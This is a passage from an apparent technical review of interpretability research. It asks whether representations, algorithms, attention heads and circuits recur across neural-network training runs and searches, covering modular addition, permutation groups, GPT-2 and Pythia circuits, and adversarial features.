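| Task | Nontrivial representations available | In all four MLPs | In all four transformers |
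|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 56 | None | None |
| S₅, reorderings of five objects | 6 | Sign, standard | Sign |
| S₆, reorderings of six objects | 10 | Standard, one of dimension 5 | One of dimension 5 |
| A₅, half of S₅ | 4 | Standard, one of dimension 3 | None |

When fewer representations are available, more of them recur across networks. Networks also learn some representations far more often than others. Across 50 MLPs trained on S₅, the sign representation (which records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps) and the standard representation were the most common, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. This doesn't contradict the symmetry argument, because representations of S₅ have different dimensions, so no relabelling turns them all into one another.

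Simplicity doesn't fully explain which representations the networks learn. Chughtai and colleagues expected representations of at most four dimensions, but the networks often learned five-dimensional ones. The networks also learned the standard representation more often than another of the same dimension that performs better for a given total size of weights.

### Two explanations of the same networks

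Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the MLP experiments on S₅ and S₆ but found no evidence that the networks store or multiply matrices, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They argued that the networks instead sort permutations into cosets. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, such as the set of all permutations that move the object in position 5 to position 1.

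One type of neuron helps to test whether *ab*, which means *b* followed by *a*, belongs to this coset. Suppose *b* moves the object from position 5 to position *i*, and *a* moves whatever is in position *j* to position 1. Then *ab* moves the object from 5 to 1 exactly when *i* = *j*. The neuron receives 2*i* − 6 from *b* and 6 − 2*j* from *a*, so its total input is

$$(2i-6)+(6-2j)=2(i-j)$$

This total is zero only when *i* = *j*. The neuron is active when the total is positive, and a partner with opposite signs is active when it is negative. If both are inactive, *ab* is in the coset. Tests like this for all 25 pairs of positions are enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

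The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they can predict the same output. In the standard representation, the trace for a permutation is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus 1. The number of objects *abc*⁻¹ leaves in place equals the number that *ab* and *c* send to the same position, which is also the number of the 25 cosets that *ab* and *c* share. A network could therefore get the same scores by multiplying matrices or by counting shared cosets. Stander and colleagues accept that the activations concentrate on particular representations but explain this as a by-product of the cosets.

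Some of their measurements support the coset explanation. In 128 S₅ models and 100 S₆ models, the vast majority of neurons received nearly the same input from every permutation in a coset. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. The average was about zero for neurons whose subgroups differed only by a relabelling of the permuted objects, even though these neurons often concentrate on the same representation.

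They also changed the networks to see whether the coset account predicted the effects:

| Change to the S₅ models | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the embeddings of *a* and *b* | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% |
| Replace max(0, *x*) by the absolute value of *x* | 100%, with lower loss |

The sign tests don't separate the two accounts, because in the matrix account too, reversing one matrix would reverse the product and reversing both would leave it unchanged. The absolute-value test is more useful. In the coset account, taking absolute values would let a single neuron detect both positive and negative totals, so the network should improve. Stander and colleagues say the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

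The choice between these explanations also affects what counts as recurring across runs. Neurons based on one ten-element subgroup concentrated on different representations in different runs. By Chughtai and colleagues' definition, these runs have different circuits, but Stander and colleagues see the same coset circuit in each. Training more networks from different seeds would not have settled the disagreement, because neurons would repeatedly concentrate on representations under either explanation.

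In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later proposed another structure, the ρ-set circuit. They used compact proofs, which are meant to turn an explanation of a network into a guarantee about its accuracy, with less computation than checking every input would take.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also differ in how they combine the same two angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They call the method Nanda and colleagues described the clock, because it adds angles like hours on a clock. This method requires the network to multiply features of *a* by features of *b*, which attention can do.

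When they fixed the attention so that it was the same for all inputs, the network used a different method, which they call the pizza. It takes the average of the two points on the circle, which lies somewhere inside it:

$$\tfrac12(\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b)=\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\;\sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which slice of the circle the average is in. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from max(0, ·). The two methods give different scores:

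$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos w_k(a+b-c),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\Big|\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The pizza network was right 32.8 per cent of the time with only one circle left in its embedding and 91.4 per cent of the time with three, while the clock network was always right with three.

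For each circle separately, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the pizza network's scores, while the clock formula explained only 75 per cent. Zhong and colleagues also defined distance irrelevance, which compares the variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b* to its variation across all pairs. Distance irrelevance was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

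In experiments that blended ordinary attention with constant attention in different proportions, networks with mostly constant attention learned the pizza algorithm, and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm. The change between the two was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the clock algorithm, perhaps because width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention. Some networks may combine both algorithms, using some circles for one and some for the other.

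These results apply to a minority of the networks. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy, 34 per cent had embeddings that met the strict test for circles, and at most 12 per cent of deeper ones did. The rest had embeddings that looked like lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these for future work. Some may be less unusual than they look, since one resembled a Lissajous curve, the shape produced by plotting waves of different frequencies against each other.

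### A single description for all of them

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clocks, pizzas and MLPs are all versions of one algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because only 10 is on both lists.

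A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but a frequency can still roughly narrow down the answer. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle, so a neuron that is active when the answer is 50 is usually also active when it is 42 or 58. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency gives different sets, and adding up the evidence from several frequencies leaves one clear answer. Relabelling the numbers so that neighbours on the circle are consecutive makes neurons from a clock, a pizza and an MLP all look like waves of frequency 1.

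This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it draws *m* frequencies at random for a modulus *n*. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every other by more than a fraction δ of its own score if

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

For *n* = 113, a lead of 10 per cent and a probability of 90 per cent, this gives six frequencies. A modulus ten times as large needs only eight. McCracken and colleagues counted frequencies in clocks, pizzas and MLPs over a wide range of moduli, and the counts closely followed a logarithmic curve. The theorem assumes that frequencies are drawn uniformly, so this result is not a separate test of that assumption.

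The logarithmic rule applies to networks that have a trainable embedding or more than one hidden layer. Networks with neither learn all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus. The strict intersection of two such networks would therefore contain every frequency instead of being empty.

### Choosing the level of description

Whether independent runs agree depends on what the researcher compares:

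| Description | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|
| Which frequencies the network uses | About as much as chance, if it uses only a few |
| Whether it is a clock or a pizza | Depends on attention and width |
| Combining evidence from several frequencies | General, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Adding correctly | Complete, because researchers kept only successful runs |

The last description makes universality true by definition. A researcher who finds no agreement at one level of description can always use a coarser one until agreement appears. Similar choices arise when deciding whether two single features, rather than two whole algorithms, are the same.

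Matching alone cannot prevent this. The best protection is to choose the description and the similarity measure, and decide what result would count as a failure, before comparing the runs. Chughtai and colleagues' expectation about the dimensions of representations was specific enough to be wrong. McCracken and colleagues' logarithmic rule could also have failed, because the number of frequencies might have grown in proportion to the modulus.

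A description should also be false of networks that work differently. Early in training, before the S₅ networks could answer unseen pairs, Stander and colleagues' measure showed almost no concentration on cosets. The measure changed sharply as the loss on those pairs fell. The coset description therefore excludes networks that have only memorised their training data, whereas a vague one such as "uses group structure" might not.

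When two descriptions fit the same activations, changing the network can distinguish them only if they predict different effects. Stander and colleagues could run such tests on every possible input and had a complete list of subgroups to consider. Even then, descriptions at several levels of detail can pass the tests. The clock and pizza algorithms both combine evidence from several frequencies, but they make different mistakes when reduced to one circle. A researcher who wants to predict those mistakes needs the more detailed description, even though it recurs in fewer networks.

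## Attention heads and circuits across training runs

The circuits that researchers have traced in language models consist mainly of attention heads. Researchers usually identify particular heads, such as head 7 of layer 10, and assign each one a role. If no head in a retrained copy behaves the same way, the circuit is specific to the original network rather than a general result of the training procedure.

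### Heads in retrained models

Bali and colleagues trained 26 designs of GPT-style model. Twenty-four are small and cover every combination of depth (two, four or eight layers), heads per layer (8 or 16), MLP layers (with or without) and optimiser (Adam or AdamW). The other two are GPT-2 Small with each optimiser. They trained each small design 50 times and each GPT-2 design five times, for a total of 1,210 models.

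In one respect, heads are easier to compare than neurons. A head's attention pattern on a text is a table with one row and one column for each token, so a given entry refers to the same pair of tokens in every run. For each head *h* in one anchor run, the stability score is

$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\;\max_{h'}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A_h(p),\,A_{h'}(p)\big)$$

Here *A*ₕ(*p*) is the head's attention pattern on prompt *p*, written as one long list of numbers. The score averages the cosine similarity over 100 prompts, takes the highest average among the heads *h*′ in the same layer of another run *n*, and then averages these highest values over all the other runs. Several heads may have the same best match.

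In one design with eight layers and eight heads per layer, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1, about 0.70 in layer 5, and higher again near the output. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper networks. In the eight- and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was usually between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the network. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores slightly. The best match for most heads was still at about the same depth, but for heads in the middle layers it was more often in a neighbouring layer.

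#### What the similarity score leaves open

A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated heads would score, and that baseline differs between layers. Bali and colleagues also compared each head with the others in its own layer and run. Heads in early and late layers resembled one another much more than heads in middle layers did. When all the heads in a layer are alike, any of them will match any other well, so a high score doesn't show that a particular head recurred. Some of the dip in scores in the middle layers may therefore come from heads being more distinct there. Subtracting the similarity between different heads in the same layer would help separate recurrence of particular heads from this general similarity, much as Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline from their neuron correlations.

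Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from five to 50 words, which Bali and colleagues attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. But short prompts make even unrelated heads look alike. Suppose one head always attends to the first token and another always attends to the previous token. They agree on the first row of the table because the first token can attend only to itself, and on the second row because the first token is also the previous one. They disagree on every later row, so their cosine for a prompt of *n* tokens is 2/*n*, which is 0.4 for five tokens and 0.04 for 50.

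#### The effect of the optimiser

Models trained with AdamW had more stable heads than those trained with Adam. The improvement was clear in the 8- and 12-layer designs and in every design without MLP layers, but small in the shallow designs with MLP layers. Models trained with either optimizer predicted text almost equally well. Bali and colleagues chose AdamW, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, because layers with larger query weights (which help determine where a head attends) tended to be less stable.

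The correlation between weight size and stability varied a lot between designs. It ranged from −0.84 to −0.03 across the eight-layer designs, and was −0.51 and −0.82 for the two GPT-2 designs. The correlations of exactly 1 or −1 for two-layer designs mean little, because a line always passes through two points.

AdamW may also raise the scores partly by making heads less selective. Smaller query weights tend to spread a head's attention more evenly, and two heads that both attend evenly to everything have a cosine similarity of 1. Comparing the similarity of different heads within a layer under the two optimisers would test this.

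#### The residual stream and the importance of unstable heads

The residual stream scored higher than the heads in every design, which fits with the retrained models behaving alike. However, Bali and colleagues measured the stream with CKA and the heads with the cosine similarity between attention patterns. These scales are different, and CKA can stay high even when two layers differ in many minor directions, so the scores don't show how much more stable the stream is.

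Bali and colleagues also claim that unstable heads matter more in later layers. To measure each head's importance, they set its output to zero in the anchor run and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. They then correlated importance with stability within each layer. The correlations became more negative with depth, but they describe them as small and somewhat noisy. Each correlation is calculated from only 8, 12 or 16 heads, and with 8 heads it has to be beyond about ±0.71 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The claim is a reasonable hypothesis, but one anchor run per design is weak evidence for it.

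### From heads to circuits

Even if every head had a perfect counterpart, the heads could be connected differently. Studies of whole circuits have mostly not compared seeds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Tigges and colleagues, who followed circuits through the training of Pythia models of several sizes, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithm stayed stable over 300 billion tokens while the components that carried it out changed. This resembles the modular addition networks, where different runs used the same kind of algorithm with different frequencies. But these comparisons were across model sizes and training stages, not seeds, and Tigges and colleagues compared whole heads rather than the connections between them.

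Before comparing circuits across seeds, a researcher needs to know how reliably a search finds the same circuit twice in one model. The search treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers, with an edge from each node to every later node that receives its output. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 such edges. The researcher chooses a task and looks for a small set of edges that is enough to perform it. In the indirect object task, for example, the model should continue the prompt "Then, Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to" with "Justin".

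To switch an edge off, the researcher replaces the signal it carries with zero or with the signal from an altered prompt. Testing every possible set of edges is out of the question, so the search methods take shortcuts:

- ACDC works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose removal changes the predictions by less than a threshold.
- Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, and keeps the edges with the highest scores.
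- Edge Pruning and DiscoGP give each edge a switch and train the switches, so that as few as possible stay on while the task still works.

### Repeating the search on one model

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They measured the exact effect of switching off each edge of GPT-2 Small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean effect, and for gradient estimates of the same effects it often exceeded the mean. Some of the instability therefore comes from the model, because an edge's effect varies between prompts, and some comes from the approximation.

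To see how this affects circuits, they resampled the prompts 100 times with replacement and repeated the search each time. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits, followed by the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differed from the full model's:

| Task | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
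| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |
| Choosing a later year | not listed | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |

An index of 0.67 means two circuits of equal size share about 80 per cent of their edges, and 0.33 means they share half. On average, resampling changed the circuits more than paraphrasing the prompts or using new prompts from the same source did.

The Llama circuits for the indirect object task gave different answers from the full model on about two thirds of the prompts, so the low overlap between them is poor evidence that the model has several mechanisms. The later-year task provides better evidence, because its circuits matched the model on 79 per cent of prompts and still had little in common.

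Méloux and colleagues also varied both the search settings and the prompts. Across 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 Small, only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared. Every search excluded the other edges, nearly 99 per cent of the total. The included edges varied much more from circuit to circuit. Only 231 appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits, and 94 in at least three tenths. The paper reports that seven edges were in over 80 per cent of the circuits, but its ranked list shows only four above that level, with the seventh at 72 per cent. The most common edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, was in 91.5 per cent of the circuits. No edge was in all 330, so the strict intersection is empty.

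Some of the disagreement comes from circuits having different sizes. In one comparison on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing two settings gave circuits with 10 and 28 edges that shared only three, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They note that instability does not prove that several circuits are equally valid, since better estimates or more prompts might reduce the instability.

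#### Twenty searches with trained switches

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) repeated the search 20 times on the same model and task, with different random starting switches each time. They searched for circuits that still perform the task when every other edge carries zero, which they call sheaves. On the indirect object task in Pythia-160M, the average sheaf had 2,303 edges. Only 50 edges were in all 20 sheaves, while 11,112 were in at least one. In GPT-2 Small, 20 edges were in every sheaf and 6,560 were in at least one.

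These intersections are very small, but the searches overlapped far more than they would by chance. Twenty random sets of 987 edges, the average size in GPT-2 Small, would almost certainly have no edge in common and would cover about 15,000 edges in total. The intersection fell from 897 edges after the first search to 292 after the second, 64 after the fifth and 32 after the tenth, then only to 20 after the twentieth. On average, an edge found by all of the first ten searches had about a 95 per cent chance of being found by each further one. As with SAE features, a small group of edges recurs in almost every run, while most do not.

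Chen and colleagues also added a penalty for reusing edges from earlier sheaves. With this penalty, they found two sheaves for the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289. Both answered every prompt correctly, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges.

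The search method makes a large difference to how much recurs. These results are all for the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small:

| Search | What changed between searches | Average edges | In every circuit | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP | Random seed of the search | 987 | 20 | 6,560 |
| DiscoGP with the reuse penalty | Random seed of the search | 929 | 11 | 7,382 |
| Edge Pruning, trained on the correct answer | Random seed of the search | 320 | 35 | 644 |
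| Edge Pruning, trained on the model's full output | Random seed of the search | 499 | 226 | 787 |
| ACDC, edges off carry signals from an altered prompt | Order of heads within each layer | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| ACDC, edges off carry zero | Order of heads within each layer | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |

The number of searches may differ between methods, and more searches would shrink the intersection and enlarge the union. Still, the circuits found by Edge Pruning agreed much better when they had to preserve the model's probabilities for every next token and not just the choice between two names. Fewer circuits can meet a more demanding target. The SAEs of Braun and colleagues also agreed least when they only had to preserve the output.

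### What redundancy does to an intersection

Suppose a task has two steps. Only edge A can perform the first step, but either B or C can perform the second. A search that minimizes the number of edges returns either {A, B} or {A, C}. If the choice between them is random, the strict intersection of the circuits from several searches will probably be {A}, which can't perform the second step even though every circuit could.

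A more lenient rule doesn't necessarily help. B and C each appear in about half of the searches, so a rule that requires an edge to appear in 60 per cent of them would usually remove both. With ten interchangeable edges, each would appear in only a tenth. The voting rules that work well for noisy matches depend on real features usually reappearing, but a feature with substitutes may not. A better filter would group edges that can replace one another, then check whether each search found at least one member of the group.

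Redundancy also makes the importance of an edge depend on which other edges are present. Removing B from the full model has no effect while C remains, but removing B from the circuit {A, B} breaks it. Testing the full model by removing one edge at a time would therefore make both B and C look unimportant.

#### A working core of three edges

Chen and colleagues intersected many sheaves from GPT-2 Small for the indirect object task and kept only the edges that lay on a path from input to output, since an arbitrary intersection may not be connected. The 11 remaining edges still gave accuracy above 90 per cent, which is surprising because the intersection should not work at all if the task were redundant throughout. Within those 11, they found three edges that reached 86.7 per cent alone. These three form a chain from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 7 of layer 10, and then to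 the output.

Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are not essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more. The researchers also split the task into its two sentence patterns, defined by which name comes first, and found sparse circuits for each pattern that used none of the three edges.

Other results in the same paper suggest a shared core. Removing all three edges from the sheaves lowered average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, about the same as guessing between two names. When Chen and colleagues banned all three from the start, the search could no longer find a circuit for the whole task with accuracy above 80 per cent. Removing any two from the full model left accuracy at about 31 per cent, so the model usually preferred the wrong name. A single chain cannot explain this, because cutting one link should do as much damage as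 cutting two, so the edges must also affect the answer through other routes.

A similar question arises for the two sheaves that share only 96 edges. When Chen and colleagues switched off all the edges of the first sheaf and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46 per cent. The remaining model still contained 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges, and the second sheaf alone was always right. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the thousands of other active edges interfere with the second sheaf. Restoring only the shared edges would show which explanation is correct.

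These accuracies measure how often a circuit gives the right name a higher score than one wrong name, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. A few edges may be enough to favour the right name without carrying out most of what the model does.

#### A counting argument for many circuits

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. They assume that each edge adds a fixed contribution to the model's output scores on each test input, so that a circuit's effect is roughly the sum of its edges' contributions. Let *E* be the number of edges in the model, *s* the number in each circuit, *B* the largest contribution any edge makes to any score, and *D* the number of scores recorded over all the test inputs. Two different circuits must have total contributions within δ of each other on every score if

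$$\binom{E}{s}>\left(\left\lceil\frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil+1\right)^{D}$$

The left side is the number of possible circuits, and the right side is a limit on how many distinguishable outcomes they can have. If there are more circuits than outcomes, at least two circuits must share an outcome. A similar count shows that, if the excess is large enough, two circuits that share an outcome have little overlap.

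This argument proves that two circuits agree with each other, but not that either agrees with the full model, since both could be wrong in the same way. A later step in the proof requires both to be close to the full model, which would need a further assumption. The right side of the condition also grows exponentially with the number of test inputs, so a more thorough test makes the condition harder to satisfy. The evidence that many working circuits exist is therefore mainly experimental.

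### Different circuits, same computation

Finding many circuits for one task doesn't show that the model performs the task in many ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains a random sequence of tokens, then some unrelated tokens, then the start of the first sequence again, which the model has to continue. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands in their natural proportions. They ran ACDC on three samples per condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

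Circuits from different bands overlapped almost as much as circuits from two samples of the same band. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.366 for different bands and 0.385 for the same band, so nearly all the difference between circuits came from repeating the search. Across the five models, the gap between these two figures was never more than 0.032.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then grouped the edges by the number of conditions in which they appeared:

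| Edges kept | Result |
|---|---|
| All five conditions | 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model, falling to 14% in the largest |
| At least three of five | At least 99% of the remaining gap closed, in the four models with 160 million parameters or more |
| Exactly one | No correct answers when used alone |

The strict intersection therefore loses much of the circuit, and it loses more in larger models. A majority rule keeps nearly all of the circuit because, unlike in the example with B and C, most of the important edges appear in a majority of the runs.

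Edges found in only one condition behave like substitutes. They add almost nothing to a circuit that already has the majority edges. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues added one band's specific edges to the strict intersection, accuracy on that band rose by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model. The same number of random edges added at most three points. The band-specific edges also raised accuracy on the other bands, by 81 to 97 per cent as much, so they do not specialise in the band where the search found them.

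Two further tests support the idea of one mechanism. Circuits from different samples of the same band performed almost equally well on each other's prompts, even in the largest model, where only 21 to 27 per cent of their edges appeared in all three samples. The researchers also replaced the activity that the model computes just before its prediction with activity from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94 per cent of the time.

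To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should answer from a memorised table. In six models, removing components directly had already confirmed that the rules relied on different parts. Their tests correctly found that the mechanisms differed in both structure and function. The main result was also similar on a second task, subject–verb agreement.

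#### Weighing the two results

Chen et al. and Bayat Makou et al. agree that repeated circuit searches on one model return different edges. Chen et al. conclude that a task has many competing mechanisms, while Bayat Makou et al. conclude that many circuits can be samples of a single mechanism.

The second group has more direct evidence for its interpretation because it tested whether parts of the circuits could replace one another. Chen and colleagues showed that sheaves with little overlap reach the same accuracy and distribute their edges differently across layers, but they didn't show that the sheaves compute the answer differently. Training the switches could also assemble a subgraph that performs the task in a way the full model never uses. Running the same search on a model with random weights would show how easily this happens.

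The studies also differ in ways that limit the comparison. The copying task counts an answer as correct only if the right token scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary, which is much harder than outscoring one other name. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly replaced the signal in unused edges with one from an altered prompt, whereas Chen and colleagues set it to zero. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used zeros, their circuits in the three largest models performed near chance. Their conclusion therefore holds only for circuits that run with plausible background activity. It also concerns only edges between whole components, so the features inside those components might still differ between bands.

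#### Heads recur more easily than edges

How much circuits seem to overlap depends on whether a researcher counts nodes or edges. In the two sheaves whose edges overlapped by 4.1 per cent, the nodes overlapped by 64 per cent. But each sheaf contained about 70 per cent of all the nodes, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54 per cent, so the high node overlap is mostly a result of including so many nodes.

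Accuracy tests can hide the same problem. Many studies test a circuit with all the outgoing edges of its components, including edges that the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the strict intersection both ways, it scored between 12 and 62 per cent with only its own edges, and between 51 and 99 per cent with every outgoing edge of its components. A claim that two runs share a circuit can therefore mean that they share connections, or only that they use many of the same heads.

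In most of the models, the strict intersection on the copying task contained a disproportionate number of previous-token heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one, and of the induction heads that build on them. In the largest model, it included all 25 heads with the characteristic induction pattern. This is reassuring, because researchers had identified this mechanism by other means. It also shows that a strict intersection can contain the right heads and still lack many of the connections they need.

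### Intersecting circuits across model seeds

All these circuit experiments keep the model fixed and vary the prompts, the search or its settings. Bali and colleagues retrained the model but compared single heads, not circuits. Chughtai and colleagues compared the mechanisms of retrained networks, but only on small algebraic tasks. None of these studies finds a circuit in each of several retrained language models and intersects the results, although public sets of such models, like PolyPythias, would make this possible.

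To work across training runs, the existing methods for keeping recurring edges would need an extra step to match edges between models. Within one model, an edge has the same name in every search, so a researcher can count how often it appears across samples of prompts, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, or across pruning settings. Comparing settings adds nothing if they only apply different cutoffs to the same list of scores, because each stricter circuit then lies inside the looser ones, and the intersection of all of them is the circuit from the strictest cutoff.

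Attention heads have no common labels across model seeds, so they have to be matched before their circuits can be compared. Matching errors accumulate as circuits get larger. If 80 per cent of heads are matched correctly and errors are independent, both heads in an edge are correct 64 per cent of the time. For a chain of three heads this falls to 51 per cent, and for five to 33 per cent. A strict intersection could therefore miss even a perfectly universal circuit if the heads are badly matched. MLPs cause less trouble because each layer has only one, so they can be paired by depth.

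To compare circuits between models convincingly, researchers would need to repeat the circuit search several times in each model, using new prompts each time, and keep only the edges that enough of those searches find. They would then match the heads and compare the overlap between models with the overlap between repeated searches on one model. In GPT-2 Small, Méloux and colleagues measured an average overlap index of 0.67 for the indirect object task when only the sample of prompts changed. If single searches on two retrained copies gave an index of 0.60, their results would be nearly as similar as those of two searches on the same network. An index of 0.20 would suggest a real difference, provided the head matching was reliable.

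Redundancy would still complicate the result, because if a model can perform a step through either of two heads, one training run might rely mainly on the first and another on the second. The edges would then differ, and the models might also fail differently when a researcher removes a head. Testing those failures in both models would show whether the difference in edges matters, which can't be determined from edge overlap alone.

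## What recurrence does and does not show about a feature

A feature that recurs in every training run is not necessarily real, important or reliable, which are three separate properties. Here, a feature is real if the network learned it from the data instead of inheriting it from the architecture. It is important if the network's output depends on it, and reliable if it still works when the inputs change.

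Recurrence is evidence for one of these properties only if features that lack the property recur less often. For the first property, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid\text{recurs})}{P(\text{not real}\mid\text{recurs})}=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{not real})}\times\frac{P(\text{recurs}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{recurs}\mid\text{not real})}$$

If artefacts of the architecture recur as often as learned features do, the last fraction is 1 and recurrence is no evidence that a feature was learned. Training networks with more seeds helps rule out only artefacts that vary from seed to seed.

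### Two meanings of "robust"

Researchers call a feature robust if it recurs across seeds, but also if it stays dependable when inputs change. (For Méloux and colleagues, robustness means something else again, that a circuit stays the same when the researcher changes the settings of the search.)

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define dependability for a classifier with two classes, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. They treat a feature *f* as any function of the input, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct class, and robustly useful if it still does after an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ to every input:

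$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A feature can easily be useful on ordinary inputs but fail when an adversary changes them slightly. Suppose an image has 3,000 independent pixel values, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a feature adds them up with weights of ±1/√3000. If the average of *y f*(*x*) is 0.5, the feature is quite useful. But moving every pixel by 0.05 in the wrong direction lowers *y f*(*x*) by 0.05 × √3000, or about 2.7, so the average becomes −2.2. Every run could still learn this feature, because ordinary training favors useful features and includes no adversary.

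### Shared patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. These changes often cause errors in other networks, even ones with different architectures and separately sampled training data. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that this happens because the networks learn the same fragile but predictive patterns.

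To test this, they chose a new class for each training image and altered the image slightly until a trained classifier assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image to match, so a photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new classifiers on these images alone and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
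|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new labels look wrong to a person, so the classifiers must have learned mostly from the tiny alterations, and what they learned also worked on unaltered photographs. The last row is the most convincing, because if every dog is labelled "cat", a classifier that relies on visible features will get ordinary dogs wrong. The random version is slightly weaker evidence, because Gabriel Goh found that robust features had leaked into it and could account for a small part of the accuracy.

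Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the last kind of data, made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of the same architecture. But some adversarial examples do not exploit a shared pattern. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer between networks, and found that networks cannot learn a good classifier from them.

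A filter based on recurrence would therefore probably keep many fragile features. The experiment showed that networks respond to the same patterns, but it did not match individual features, so the networks may not have matching neurons or directions for those patterns. Fragile features are real properties of the photographs, and anyone who wants to know how the networks classify images needs to include them, but they are a poor choice for someone who wants features that survive small changes to the input.

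Varying the training objective may filter out more fragile features than varying the seed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that these features are useful within one training paradigm but not across paradigms. For instance, adversarial examples hardly transferred between supervised learning and contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise different versions of the same image without using labels. However, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same patterns as robust ones, in which case any such filter could have difficulty removing one without the other.

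### Shortcuts in the training data

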